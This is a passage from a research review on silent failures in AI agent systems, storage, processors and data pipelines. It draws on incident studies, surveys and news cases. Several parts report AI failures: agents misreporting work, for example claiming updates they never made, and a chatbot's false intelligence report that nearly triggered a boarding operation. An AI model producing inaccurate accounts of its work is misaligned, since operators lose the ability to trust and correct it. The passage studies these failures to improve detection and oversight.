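
Among the lost errors, the 67 empty checks could have been detected from the graph. A check that tests a file or a setting has to read it, so the graph should contain a "used" link from the check to that item. The empty checks would have no such link, so a rule that every check must use at least one input would have found them at the first daily audit. Receipts would be more useful for the "502: Bad Gateway" message. The user already knew that the evening digest had failed, so a stored copy of the original response would not have reduced detection latency, but it would have shortened the diagnosis by showing that a provider's free quota had run out.

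Wrong assumptions usually leave the provenance graph unchanged. The program that put the wrong text in the title read the correct answer from the model and wrote to the correct message, much as agent A read the correct PDF. But in another incident of this class, a program looked for a settings file in three places, did not find it, and ran without its usual filters for five days. A rule that every run must use the settings file would have exposed this on the first run.

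The unscheduled job should have run at 22:30, and Wu writes that the user noticed 48 hours later, after two missed runs. Wu then built a program that compares the list of declared jobs with the scheduler's list. During a week of observation, both lists contained 36 jobs and the program raised no false alarms. The governance audit runs at 07:00 every day, so it could have found the missing job within 8.5 hours of the first missed run.

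The system already had a check for unscheduled jobs when this incident happened, but the check searched for only one of two possible warnings and missed the relevant one. Wu let the new audit correct the scheduler automatically, and a bug made it add duplicate entries three times. Since then, the audit has only reported differences.

A provenance recorder could fail in the same way as the backup. If macOS had denied the recorder access to the external drive, the graph might have looked normal while containing no files from that drive. Wu's diagnostic tools now record "denied" separately from "empty", and a recorder would need to do the same. A simpler invariant, that the newest file on the backup drive must be less than a day old, would have raised an alarm on the second day.

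All of these rules were written after the incidents. Since 12 of the 15 reviewed incidents involved something nobody had thought to test, the rules are weak evidence of what the developers would have written beforehand. Provenance has one advantage here, because some of its rules don't depend on a particular job. Without having seen any of these incidents, a developer could require that results never derive from failed calls, that every check reads something, and that every claimed model call has a receipt.

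### One system and its operators

Wu's study covers one system on one computer, and its classes may generalize better than its numbers. The 70% figure, for instance, may reflect an unusually attentive user. At a company whose agents write to databases that few people read, readers would probably catch a smaller share of failures and take longer to do so.

Wu and Claude, Anthropic's model, ran the system together and classified the incidents without an independent coder. Claude also helped write the investigations and drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. The study is about models that turn errors into believable stories, so this arrangement risks making the causes look tidier than they were. The code and all 22 investigations are public, so other people can check the dates and counts, but they can't recover incidents that Wu and Claude never noticed. The sample therefore excludes failures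 that are still silent, which may include the longest-running ones.

### Recurring failures in two other projects

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, describes a larger record from another personal system, in which three AI agent tools edit text files and scripts for job applications, language study and deadlines. Over about six weeks, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recorded 118 failures, including loud ones such as a provider's outage. The largest group was outdated documentation, with 48 cases. Another 20 were wrong facts stated by an agent.

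Out-of-date documents are a kind of stale input, because the agents read them as instructions. Of the 48 cases, 35 were discovered on a single day, when Hassanzadeh Aliabadi ran two full audits. The record gives the date somebody first saw each failure, so it doesn't show how long the documents had been wrong.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested how well a model can find out-of-date statements, using an old copy of the files with 47 known ones and 20 planted errors. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found an average of 50% of the known statements per run, and at least 93% of what it reported was correct. The true share of out-of-date statements it finds may be lower than 50%, because a model had first found 22 of the 47 in an earlier audit.

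A new form of the problem appeared within one to nine days after each new check. In September, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a check for files that must change together, which is a simple form of declared lineage. The documents then contained wrong counts of scripts and skills (instruction files for particular tasks). After a check for those counts, they contained the names of scripts that no longer existed.

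Across all types, 39 failures recurred after a repair, 8 did not, and the outcome of the other 71 is unknown. Recurrences make up 83% of the known outcomes, but this is not the share of all repairs that failed, because a failure counted as recurring as soon as it happened again but as solved only after at least seven days without a repeat.

In a further experiment, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the tasks behind five past failures, with and without the repair, and ran each version three times. The agent completed four of the five tasks. In three of these, the failure did not happen even without the repair. In the fourth, a wrong count in the documentation recurred when the automatic check was absent, and the check prevented it in every run. Three runs per version provide only weak evidence, but the results suggest that better models make some rules unnecessary and still need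 checks on stale data.

Two models each classified the 118 failures, and their agreement on the type of failure was 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second model worked from summaries the first had written, so the two were not fully independent. Wu's study has no measure of agreement.

*The Feature That Has Never Worked* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes how AI agents write and maintain an app for live music fans. When an agent makes a mistake, it must record the incident in a database. Of the first 64 incidents, 13 involved a silent failure, not counting any that nobody has noticed.

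The app should mark a concert as live when it starts. A background program compares the start times with the clock every minute, and it broke repeatedly in its first two weeks. One code change left the program unable to read the start times, but it kept running and found no concerts for 48 hours, and nobody noticed. Meiklejohn found a later failure after opening the app at home during a concert and seeing the concert still listed as scheduled.

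An invariant would suit this case. The app should not list a concert as scheduled after its start time, and a separate program could test this every few minutes. The test would have to read the times differently, or the same fault could disable it too.

An earlier failure in the same app was an omission. Meiklejohn had asked an agent to find the coordinates of every venue, and the job appeared to finish. Much later, while investigating another problem, Meiklejohn discovered that 204 of 684 scheduled concerts had no coordinates. Comparing the number of concerts with coordinates to the total when the job ended would have revealed the gap.

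When Meiklejohn asked an agent to avoid repeating a mistake, it added a sentence to the database promising to check its queries in future. Meiklejohn now accepts only automated protections, 56 of which are running. Wu reached a similar conclusion about lessons recorded only as written rules.

### Larger systems

*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes seven kinds of failure in systems that process around a billion events a day, and gives approximate detection times for three of them.

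| Failure | How people found it | Detection time |
|---|---|---|
| The system picked the wrong client from two similar records | Unusual patterns in later decisions | Several days |
| Recommendations became repetitive | A deliberate review of their variety | 1 to 2 weeks |
| A ranking system favoured clicks over useful content | Falling user retention and internal reviews | Several weeks |

The first of these resembles agent A's mistake. The system chose a near-duplicate of the right client, the next step fetched that client's profile, and a later step applied the risk rules to it. Every step passed its own validation. Here too, a provenance graph would help only after somebody knew about the error.

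In another case, a service that supplies user profiles was slow to respond, so the system used old or default values. It then approved some requests that it should have refused, and the logs showed no failure. Engineers found the problem by comparing the times of slow responses with changes in the decisions. Versioned lineage could help by marking each decision that relied on an old copy of a profile.

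Pandey's examples suggest that large organisations can use their statistics to find silent failures without anyone reading individual results. However, the evidence is thin because Pandey does not name the systems or say how many incidents there were, and some of the examples are recommendation systems rather than agents that use a language model.

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (Liu, 2026) draws on more than 100,000 agent interactions. It reports that failing components never flagged their own failures, and that wrong output or an outside audit always revealed them. Liu works for a technology company, proposes an engineering remedy in the same paper, and gives no detection times for individual incidents, so the paper adds little to Wu's more detailed record.

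*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger sample, drawn from Microsoft's incident database from June 2020 to February 2024. It covers hundreds of thousands of incidents in services that provide AI models to customers. People reported 38.3% of these incidents, and automated monitors found the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%.

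The monitors for AI services also raised more false alarms, at 11.0% compared with 3.8% for other services. Chen and colleagues suggest that many of these monitors were adapted from ones built for other kinds of service. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, which probably explains part of the difference.

The 38.3% and Wu's 70% measure different things. Chen and colleagues included crashes and slow responses, which monitors detect easily, while Wu included only failures that the monitors had missed. Chen's category of invalid inference, in which the service returns a bad answer without an error, is closer to what Wu counted. It made up 14.5% of the serious incidents the researchers studied in detail, and they note that users often report such cases. These are still failures of a single model response, and the researchers did not trace them into Microsoft customers'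 databases or documents.

### Public incident reports

Most companies don't publish their internal records, so some researchers use court documents, regulators' files and companies' own reports. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classifies 50 AI incidents by how people discovered them. It counts an incident as silent if people discovered it only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, typically weeks to months later. About 19 of the 36 incidents that others can verify (53%) were silent.

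The other 14 incidents are synthetic composites, although the paper's summary describes all 50 as real. Many of the cases do not involve agents. For example, Bajaj discusses the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software, which dates from 1999, as an AI failure. Court cases and regulators' files probably also overrepresent failures that lasted long enough to harm somebody, because errors that a company corrects within an hour rarely reach court.

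Public incident reports often lack the information needed to explain an agent's mistake. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that these reports omit potentially sensitive records such as the agent's reasoning or browser history. Wu proposes that every incident report should also state how long the failure went undetected and who noticed it. Who noticed it is easy to record at the time, but working out how long it went undetected requires finding out when the failure began. A provenance graph with timestamps could provide the start time by showing when the first wrong artifact appeared.

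## Field records of silent corruption in hardware, storage and data pipelines

Wu's record covers 22 incidents on one computer. Data centre operators have looked for silent errors in millions of disks and processors, and several have published their findings. These errors are easiest to detect in stored data, which should not change between being written and being read.

### Checksums and scrubbing

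A checksum is a short number that software calculates from data and stores with it. It works like a hash, although storage systems use it mainly to find accidental damage. A very simple checksum adds up the digits. Suppose a disk stores agent C's figure, 44,000,000, with the sum 8. If a fault changes the figure to 46,000,000, the digits add up to 10. The mismatch shows the data is damaged, even though the software has no information about revenue. Real checksums also catch most errors that a digit sum misses, such as two swapped digits.

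In *An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack*, Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues (2008) studied 1.53 million disks in storage systems from Network Appliance, now NetApp, over 41 months. These systems keep a checksum for every 4 KB block and check it whenever they read the block. These checks found about 400,000 mismatches on 3,855 disks. Mismatches occurred on 0.86% of the cheaper "nearline" disks and 0.065% of the enterprise disks.

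A checksum reveals corruption only when a program reads the data, so a bad block in an old accounts file may go unnoticed until the company's next audit. NetApp's systems therefore scrub their disks, using a background process that reads every block and recalculates its checksum. A full scrub took place about once every two weeks, so it should find a bad block after about a week on average, although Bairavasundaram and colleagues could not confirm that every disk was scrubbed on schedule. Once a scrub finds a bad block, the software can usually restore it from redundant data on other disks.

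The systems discovered 8% of the mismatches only while rebuilding data from the other disks. At that point, a system may need the damaged block to restore another, and the customer can lose data.

On enterprise disks, the checksum and related information add 64 bytes to every 4,096, an overhead of 1.6%. Nearline disks have a fixed sector size, so the system adds a whole sector for every eight, an overhead of 12.5%.

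Checksums also miss some failures. In a few cases, a disk reported that it had written a block when it hadn't. The old block was still there with a valid checksum, much as a database row stays unchanged when an agent falsely claims to have updated it. NetApp's systems catch many of these cases by storing each block's file and position alongside it and checking them when somebody reads the file. A scrub cannot make this check, so how long detection takes depends on when somebody next reads the file.

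The damage was concentrated on a few disks. Half of the affected disks had three mismatches or fewer, but one had 33,000, about 8% of the total. Damaged blocks were often next to each other, so a single mismatch is a good reason to check the surrounding data.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, tested its storage with fsprobe, a program that writes a known pattern to a disk, reads it back and raises an alert if anything has changed (Kelemen, 2007, *Silent Corruptions*). *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) summarises a six-month CERN study that wrote about 97 petabytes on 3,000 computers. The study found 128 MB of permanently corrupted data from 500 errors on 100 of the computers, an average of about 256 KB per error, which is far more than a single wrong bit.

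The enterprise disk specifications that Kelemen quotes allow one wrong bit in about 113 terabytes. CERN's rate of corruption was roughly a million times higher. That was still a tiny share of the data, and whether it matters depends on which data is corrupted. According to StorageMojo's *CERN's data corruption research* (2007), the laboratory expected its new collider to produce 15,000 terabytes in the following year, of which about 18 MB would be corrupt at the same rate.

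### Processors that miscalculate

A checksum can't detect errors made before it is calculated. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* that a faulty processor can produce a wrong result before the software calculates the checksum, which then matches the wrong result. Similarly, a hash of agent B's $44 million would match even if the figure was already wrong when it was hashed.

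*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit et al., 2021) describes a case at Facebook, now Meta. Before decompressing stored files, a program used a power function to calculate each file's size and skipped any file whose size was zero. On one core of one processor, this function returned 0 for 1.1⁵³ instead of about 156. So the program skipped some files that were not empty, and they never reached the output database. The machine's logs showed no errors. The problem was discovered when an application could not find its files.

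Several engineering teams had to log every step on every machine to find the one responsible. They then cut the program from 430,000 lines of machine instructions to 60 lines that reproduced the fault. The faulty core calculated 1.1⁵² correctly, and some of its wrong answers were believable. For 1.1¹⁰⁷ it returned 32,809 instead of 26,854, which nobody would recognise as wrong without repeating the calculation elsewhere.

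By 2021, Facebook had found hundreds of processors that silently produced wrong results among hundreds of thousands of machines. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem at Google, where engineers call the faulty cores "mercurial". Wang and colleagues tested more than a million processors at Alibaba over 32 months and found faults in 3.61 of every 10,000. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate that about one chip in 1,000 at Google causes silent errors.

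Google also recorded how it found the defective machines of one widely used type. Each row in the table counts only machines that the methods in the rows above missed.

| How Google found the machine | Share of defective machines | Machines per million |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in the first days after installation | 12% | 479 |
| Later tests on idle or offline machines | 29% | 1,099 |
| Suspicious crashes and similar signals | 49% | 1,886 |
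| Checks built into important services | 10% | 393 |

These figures include defects that cause only crashes. Crashes are also useful evidence of silent errors, because the same defect can cause both. One of Google's rules flags a core if it accounts for at least 80% of a machine's operating-system crashes, with at least five crashes in at least three functions within 30 days. More than 70% of the cores it flagged turned out to produce silent errors, fewer than 10% were false alarms, and the rest were unclear.

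Alibaba found 90% of its faulty processors before they entered service, but this figure isn't directly comparable with Google's 12%. Alibaba's total includes only processors that failed its tests, while Google's also includes machines that its tests had missed. Silent errors continued to occur in Alibaba's cloud services despite the testing, and one took weeks to diagnose.

### Rare deep tests and frequent brief ones

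A fleet test runs calculations with known answers on every machine. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a processor that correctly multiplies 3 by 5 but returns 10 for 3 times 4. This processor passes any test that omits 3 times 4. Temperature, voltage and age can also change the result. One device repeated the same calculations correctly every day for six months before it failed.

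Meta tests its machines with two tools. Fleetscanner runs long tests while a machine is out of service for maintenance, and Ripple runs very short tests alongside the machine's normal work. The table compares them on a large group of defects in one family of processors. The average test lengths are calculated from the totals in the paper.

| | Fleetscanner | Ripple |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a test | 59 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
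| Share of known faults it can find | 93% | 77% |
| Share that only this tool can find | 23% | 7% |
| Time to find the 70% that both can find | About 6 months | About 15 days |

If faults begin at random times, Ripple shortens the average time to detect the 70% of known faults that both tools find from about three months to about a week. Ripple also finds 7% that the longer tests miss, because some faults appear only when a processor switches rapidly between tests and other work. A company that used only Ripple would leave 23% of the known faults in service. These percentages exclude any faults that neither tool found, so the true coverage of both is lower.

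Ripple used about 100 million seconds of computing time a month across the fleet. In a fleet of a million machines, that would be 100 seconds per machine, or 0.004% of the month. Fleetscanner used about four billion seconds in total. If Fleetscanner had been running for three years, the two tools used about the same amount of computing time per year. But Ripple needed only about a thirteenth of the computing time to find the faults that both can detect.

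Meta has since shortened the interval for its deep tests. *How Meta keeps its AI hardware reliable* (2025) reports that Fleetscanner now covers every machine within 45 to 60 days. A third tool, Hardware Sentinel, looks for unusual patterns in software errors, as Google does with crashes, instead of running tests. Meta reports that Hardware Sentinel outperforms the test-based methods by 41%.

Alibaba had been running 633 tests on every processor every three months, and each round took 10.55 hours. In one group of tens of thousands of processors, 560 of those tests had never found a fault. Wang and colleagues built a system called Farron that gives more time to tests that have found faults before and limits how hot the processors get. It cut a round to 1.02 hours and detected a larger share of known errors on the six faulty processors in the evaluation. Farron still runs the other tests when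 it has time, because past results are a weaker guide to new types of fault.

Operators can also check a sample of a machine's real work. Mitra and colleagues suggest this as a low-overhead way to find defective chips eventually, because a chip with a permanent defect will keep making errors. In their tests, the median faulty processor produced 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours, or one every 51 days. If Google checked 1% of that processor's work, it would take 14 years on average to catch an error, and the machine would probably be out of service by then. Checking 10% would take about 17 months.

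Fleet tests and samples both need a correct answer to check results against. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) avoids storing answers by making a program carry out many of its instructions twice and compare the results. In a trial on more than 3,000 servers from Google's fleet that were defective or suspected to be, this method found 39% more defective servers than checking the final output of the same programs.

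ITHICA repeats an instruction on the same processor and compares the answers. Vavelidou and colleagues argue that this can expose faults because the defects most likely to survive factory testing are inconsistent ones, which give different answers depending on what else the processor is doing. ITHICA cannot detect an instruction that always gives the same wrong answer.

### Broken promises in distributed software

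Software can fail silently even when the hardware works. For example, a storage service that is supposed to keep three copies of every file might keep only two after an update. Every request still succeeds and every checksum matches, so users notice nothing until the disks holding both copies fail.

Lou, Jing and Huang (2022), in *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems*, studied 109 real failures in which one of nine widely used systems violated its guarantees without any obvious sign. They then built Oathkeeper, which infers rules about correct behaviour from past failures and checks them while the system runs. They report that these rules detected newer violations and added 1.27% overhead. This is encouraging for Wu's practice of turning each incident into a general rule.

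*Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures* (2025) derives its rules from a system's existing tests. A test might create a file, delete it and confirm that it is gone. The software could turn this into a rule that any deleted file must disappear, and check the rule on live requests. The method produced tens to hundreds of checks for each of four systems and detected 15 of 20 reproduced real failures. Converting some of Wu's unit tests into live checks might therefore have been worthwhile, though it would not have helped with behavior the tests did not cover.

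### Machine-learning data and training

Errors in a machine-learning model's data may show up only as slightly worse predictions. Breck and colleagues (2019), in *Data validation for machine learning*, describe a Google system that checks data before it reaches the models. Hundreds of product teams used it to check several petabytes a day. This is good evidence that automatic data checks can run on a very large scale, but the amount of data checked does not show what share of errors the system found.

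False alarms limit how useful such checks are. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes a method whose precision averaged 2.1 times that of an earlier one in a case study at a large technology company. If one alert in five had been correct before, about two in five would be correct with the new method, and somebody would still have to investigate the three false alarms.

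Training can also go wrong after the data has passed its checks. Meta describes two effects of a faulty chip. In the first, a calculation produces a value that isn't a valid number, which spreads through the cluster and can stop the training, alerting engineers to the problem. In the second, the chip produces a wrong number within the normal range. The other machines accept it, and training appears to continue even though the model has stopped improving. Engineers may take weeks or months to notice.

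TrainCheck (Jiang et al., 2025) can reduce this delay. It infers rules from records of good training runs and checks whether new runs follow those rules. For example, a rule might require two machines to hold identical copies of the same parameters. According to *torchtest2* (2026), TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 real silent errors within one round of updates to the model. Most of these errors were in software, such as compilers and the programs that coordinate several machines, so the result doesn't show how well TrainCheck would detect a faulty chip.

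Training code repeats the same operations thousands of times, so learned rules suit it well. The results of an agent's tool calls vary much more. In the ToolMaze experiments, learned rules caught only 46% of errors written by someone who had not seen the rule types.

### What carries over to agents

A checksum compares data with an exact value computed from it earlier. An agent's summary is new text, so it has no such reference value, and several versions could be correct. The checks on distributed software and training are better suited to agent output because they test whether a result follows a rule rather than whether it matches a copy.

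A company could also run known-answer tests on agents, for example by giving agent A a PDF with a known revenue figure every night, much as CERN wrote known patterns to its disks. This would detect a lasting fault, such as a new version of the PDF reader that always drops a column. But A could pass the test and still misread the real accounts, just as the processor that got 3 × 5 right got 3 × 4 wrong.

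Meta's experience suggests combining brief checks on every run with occasional thorough ones. The harness could test the column heading each time, and an accountant could reread a sample of the PDFs. Suppose A reads 100 PDFs a day and misreads two of them. If the accountant rereads ten a day, they will find an error about every five days. By then A will have made ten errors, and the other nine will be in the database. The company can use lineage to find them if A misreads every PDF with a particular layout, but if the errors are random, finding one helps little in finding the rest.

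Random samples work better for agents than for processors because agents fail much more often. At Google, one chip in 1,000 is faulty, and the median faulty processor makes an error every 51 days. Even the best models in Microsoft's ThinkingBox tests failed about a third of their runs. Wang and colleagues consider running every application twice too expensive because processors fail so rarely. That argument is weaker for agents, at least when an error would be serious.

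ITHICA depends on a faulty processor giving inconsistent answers. But the models in ThinkingBox failed some tasks on every run, so running an agent a second time may not expose its error. NetApp's systems can restore a damaged block from other disks because those disks hold separate data from before the damage. The nearest equivalent for the revenue figure is a separate ledger.

Lineage becomes useful once someone has identified the fault. After Facebook's engineers traced the missing files to one core, they needed to know what else that core had calculated. Dixit and colleagues warn that cleanup after silent corruption can take months. If a provenance graph records which machine ran each step, as Flowcept does for agents' tools, a forward trace from the faulty machine can list the affected results.

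The length of that list depends partly on how often the company runs its tests. If a core that handles 10,000 files a day fails a test 15 days after passing one, engineers would start with the 150,000 files it processed in between. With six months between tests, they might have to check 1.8 million. The core may have been faulty even when it passed, so they may still need to sample older files. If agent A fails a nightly known-answer test after passing the night before, the company can start with the 100 PDFs from the past day. With a monthly test, it would have about 3,000 to check.

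## Surveys and case reports on who notices first

Operators of large data centres test their machines on a schedule, so they can estimate how long a faulty disk or processor stayed in use. Few companies publish similar estimates for wrong figures in their databases, so the evidence comes mainly from surveys that ask staff how long errors last and who finds them, and from the few errors that became news.

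### Surveys of data teams

Most of these surveys come from companies that sell monitoring software. Monte Carlo, one such company, paid Wakefield Research to survey data professionals in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The results appear in TDWI's *Data Engineers Spend Two Days Per Week Firefighting Bad Data, Survey Says* (2022), Segner's *The Annual State of Data Quality Survey* (2023) and Monte Carlo's *State of Reliable AI Survey 2024* (2024). APMdigest's *Data Issues Take 2 Days to Identify and Fix* covers a 2023 survey by Bigeye, another monitoring company.

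| Year | Sponsor | Respondents | Time to detection | Business users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Monte Carlo | 300 data professionals | 75% take four hours or more | Nearly half say that problems the data team misses affect business users all or most of the time |
| 2023 | Monte Carlo | 200 data professionals | 68% take four hours or more on average | 74% say that business users identify problems first all or most of the time |
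| 2023 | Bigeye | 100 people, at least 63 of whom already had data monitoring | Usually one to two days to find and fix a problem | No figure |
| 2024 | Monte Carlo | 200 data engineers in the US | 70% take more than four hours | No figure |

In all three of Monte Carlo's surveys, about 70% of respondents said detection took roughly four hours or more. The year-to-year changes are much less informative. Segner presents the 68% as a rise from 62% in 2022, but the 2022 announcement gave 75%, so it is unclear whether detection became slower or faster. With samples of 300 and 200 people, a difference of about eight percentage points could also be due to chance.

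Segner also reports that the share of teams whose business users find problems first rose from 47% to 74% in a year. The rise is too large to be chance, but the wording seems to have changed. The 2022 announcement describes business users being "impacted" by problems that the data team misses, whereas the 2023 figure measures who identifies a problem first. A sales manager who relies on a wrong figure can be affected by it for months without noticing.

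The 74% is a share of respondents, not of incidents. If "most of the time" means more than half, and every team has the same number of incidents, business users were the first to find at least 37% of all incidents, and possibly many more.

O'Reilly's *The state of data quality in 2020* (2020), a survey by a technology publisher with less commercial interest in the result, found that data scientists and analysts are often the first to raise data quality problems. Many of the respondents worked with data themselves and may have overestimated their own part. Still, the finding fits Wu's estimate, repeated in the follow-up paper *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), that people reading the output found about 70% of silent failures.

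Survey respondents' memories are a poor guide to the number of incidents. Monte Carlo's respondents reported an average of 67 a month in 2023, while Bigeye's reported a median of five to ten in three months, or about two to three a month. A few very large teams could raise an average without affecting a median, which may explain part of the gap. But Monte Carlo's survey is also inconsistent with its own monitoring data, from which *The State of Data Quality for 2026* estimates one problem a year for every ten tables. The average respondent in 2023 had 642 tables, which implies about 64 problems a year, roughly what respondents reported for a single month.

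The surveys probably also underestimate how long silent failures last, because respondents can only describe errors that somebody found. In the 2024 survey, the longest period in the chart of answers is "3 days to a week", whereas some of Wu's failures lasted weeks or months. Monte Carlo adds that people outside the data team are more likely to discover the errors that take longest to detect. This is plausible, but the company bases it on its own experience, not on the survey answers.

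In the 2022 survey, teams that ran at least three types of test every week reported 46 incidents a month, compared with 61 for teams that tested less. However, stricter testing had no significant correlation with how much incidents affected revenue or business users. The tests may have caught mostly minor errors, or teams with serious problems may have added more tests in response.

Extra tests also produce extra alerts. In Monte Carlo's monitoring data, which covers 11 million tables, 34% of incidents were expected variations or intentional changes. The response rate fell by 15% when a chat channel received more than 50 alerts a week, and by another 20% above 100. A team could therefore receive an alert about a wrong revenue figure and never open it.

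### Surveys of people who run agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) is the most detailed survey of agent developers. The researchers work mainly at universities, IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and their funders include Amazon, Google and SAP. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main results cover the 86 respondents whose agents were in production or in a pilot.

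Only 31 people answered the question about how they evaluate their agents. Of these, 74% used human checking, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. The 74% represents 23 people, with a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 86%. Pan and colleagues write in their summary that 74% depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, and 39% combined human checking with a language-model judge.

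Human checking is also a broad category, covering both experts who approve an action before the agent takes it and users who judge the output. In the revenue example, it would include an accountant who prevents the damage by comparing the memo with the accounts. It might also include the board member who discovers the damage three days later, on remembering the real figure.

In the interviews, every team that used a model as a judge combined it with human review. In two of the systems, the judge scores its confidence in each response, and experts review the responses with low scores and a random sample of those with high scores. The random sample matters for silent failures because a wrong answer with a high score would otherwise skip expert review.

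Some agents have no quick test of success. One of the teams runs an agent that helps clinicians get insurance approvals, and the team learns about the agent's errors only through their consequences, such as a financial loss or a delayed approval for a patient. Developers of a coding agent can check its work more easily by compiling the program and running its tests.

About 68% of the surveyed agents took no more than ten steps before a person intervened, and 92.5% mainly served people rather than other software. Pan and colleagues warn against treating their numbers as fixed estimates, since many respondents came from their own professional networks. The numbers are also about a year old, and agents may now run longer between checks.

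*Autonomous operations hits an inflection point*, a survey by the monitoring software vendor Dynatrace, also reports a high level of human review. The 919 leaders surveyed, who are responsible for agents, said people verify 69% of agents' decisions. At that rate, if a company's agents made 10,000 decisions a day, people would have to verify 6,900 of them, which would take 115 hours at one minute each. Either most of these companies have few agent decisions to check, or many of the checks are very brief.

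### Having traces and using them

LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* measures recording and evaluation separately. LangChain, which sells tracing software, ran the public survey in November and December 2025 and received 1,340 responses. About half came from companies with fewer than 100 people, and 63% from the technology industry.

| | All respondents | Respondents with agents in production |
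|---|---|---|
| Some form of observability (tools that show what an agent is doing) | 89% | 94% |
| Detailed traces of steps and tool calls | 62% | 71.5% |
| Evaluation of live results | 37.3% | 44.8% |
| No evaluation | 29.5% | 22.8% |

Among respondents with agents in production, 71.5% had detailed traces but only 44.8% evaluated live results, so at least 26.7% had traces but did not evaluate live results. Some of them may have tested the agent before release, but such a test would not reveal that agent A misread this year's accounts, and the company would have no reason to open its full trace of the run.

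A company can also have records and still struggle to trace an error through them. Monte Carlo (2026) surveyed 260 people who build or manage agents at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Only 47% described their systems as easy to trace from end to end when something goes wrong. The others had to combine several tools and logs or do much of the tracing by hand. Monte Carlo also found that some teams rely on customer complaints to detect failures. In the Dynatrace survey, 44% said they manually review the messages between agents.

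Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025) reports that fewer than one in three teams were satisfied with their tools for observing and restricting agents. Cleanlab, which sells software for checking AI output, contacted 1,837 people in August 2025 but found only 95 (5%) with agents in production, compared with 57% in LangChain's survey a few months later. Cleanlab excluded pilots and counted only agents with live users, while LangChain's survey probably attracted many of its own customers. Neither figure is a good estimate for companies in general.

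More recent surveys suggest that companies use agents for work they cannot yet evaluate well. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* that 62% of IT professionals use agents to diagnose outages and 56% cannot measure the quality of the agents' output. If such an agent misidentifies the faulty component, the diagnosis is itself a silent failure, and engineers may repair something that works.

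In August 2026, 56% of respondents with autonomous agents told VentureBeat that they allowed certain changes to live systems with automated evaluation and no human review, or were preparing to allow this within a year. In *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, Plumb (2026) calls this a notable drop from 75% in July. Opinions rarely change that much in a month, so the two groups of respondents may have differed.

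Data teams worry about agents' errors, but more of them prioritize AI for coding than for testing. In a survey by dbt Labs (2026), which sells software for building data pipelines, 71% of data professionals worried about wrong or invented results reaching the people who use them. The survey had 363 respondents, according to Enterprise DNA's *dbt Labs*. dbt Labs' *2026 State of Analytics Engineering Report* (2026) found that 72% of teams prioritize AI-assisted coding and 24% prioritize AI-assisted testing, monitoring and quality control. The 71% measures concern, not how often such errors happen, and a team can test its data without AI.

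### Missing COVID-19 cases in England

Individual cases can show how an error escaped notice and what evidence people used to trace it. They are weak evidence of how long errors usually last, because they leave out most errors that somebody corrected quickly and all those that nobody has found. The public incident reports that Bajaj classified have the same problem, as do collections of cases. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of agents in use.

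One of the best-known silent data failures occurred in autumn 2020, in software that did not involve AI. Public Health England, then the government's public health agency, was collecting positive COVID-19 tests from laboratories. Its software copied the results from text files into an old Excel format that holds only 65,536 rows. Each case took many rows, so one file had room for about 1,400 cases. The software left out the rest and kept running. Between 25 September and 2 October, 15,841 cases were missing from the daily figures.

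The public dashboard showed too few infections, and contact tracers did not receive the missing cases. Patients still got their test results, so they had no reason to complain. The agency discovered the problem on the night of 2 October, about a week after the first losses, and sent the cases to the contact tracers within hours. It could do this because the original laboratory data still existed.

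A provenance graph of whole files would have linked each laboratory file to the correct Excel file, so it would have looked complete despite the missing cases. Counting the cases in both files would have taken almost no effort and revealed the loss on the first day, even if nobody knew about the row limit.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, American forces received an intelligence report that parts for a nuclear weapons programme were aboard a Chinese vessel in the Middle East (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN, 2026). According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo.

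American forces prepared to intercept and board the ship. Officials found the error shortly before the planned operation and called it off, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources and that US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

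Officials traced the claim to the analyst's chatbot, so some evidence of its origin survived. The label "a chatbot's reading of a manifest" would not have shown that the claim was false, but if the report had included it, an officer could have asked someone to read the manifest before planning began.

Churchill (2026), summarizing CNN's story in *The gate that was never there*, adds that the chatbot had combined public information with secret signals intelligence. A provenance record for the whole report would then list both sources without showing which one, if either, supported the claim about the cargo. Churchill, whose company works with AI agents, groups this case with three other AI failures and argues that no control before the action caught any of them. The ship case doesn't fit that description well, because officials stopped the boarding in time.

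### A deleted database and invented users

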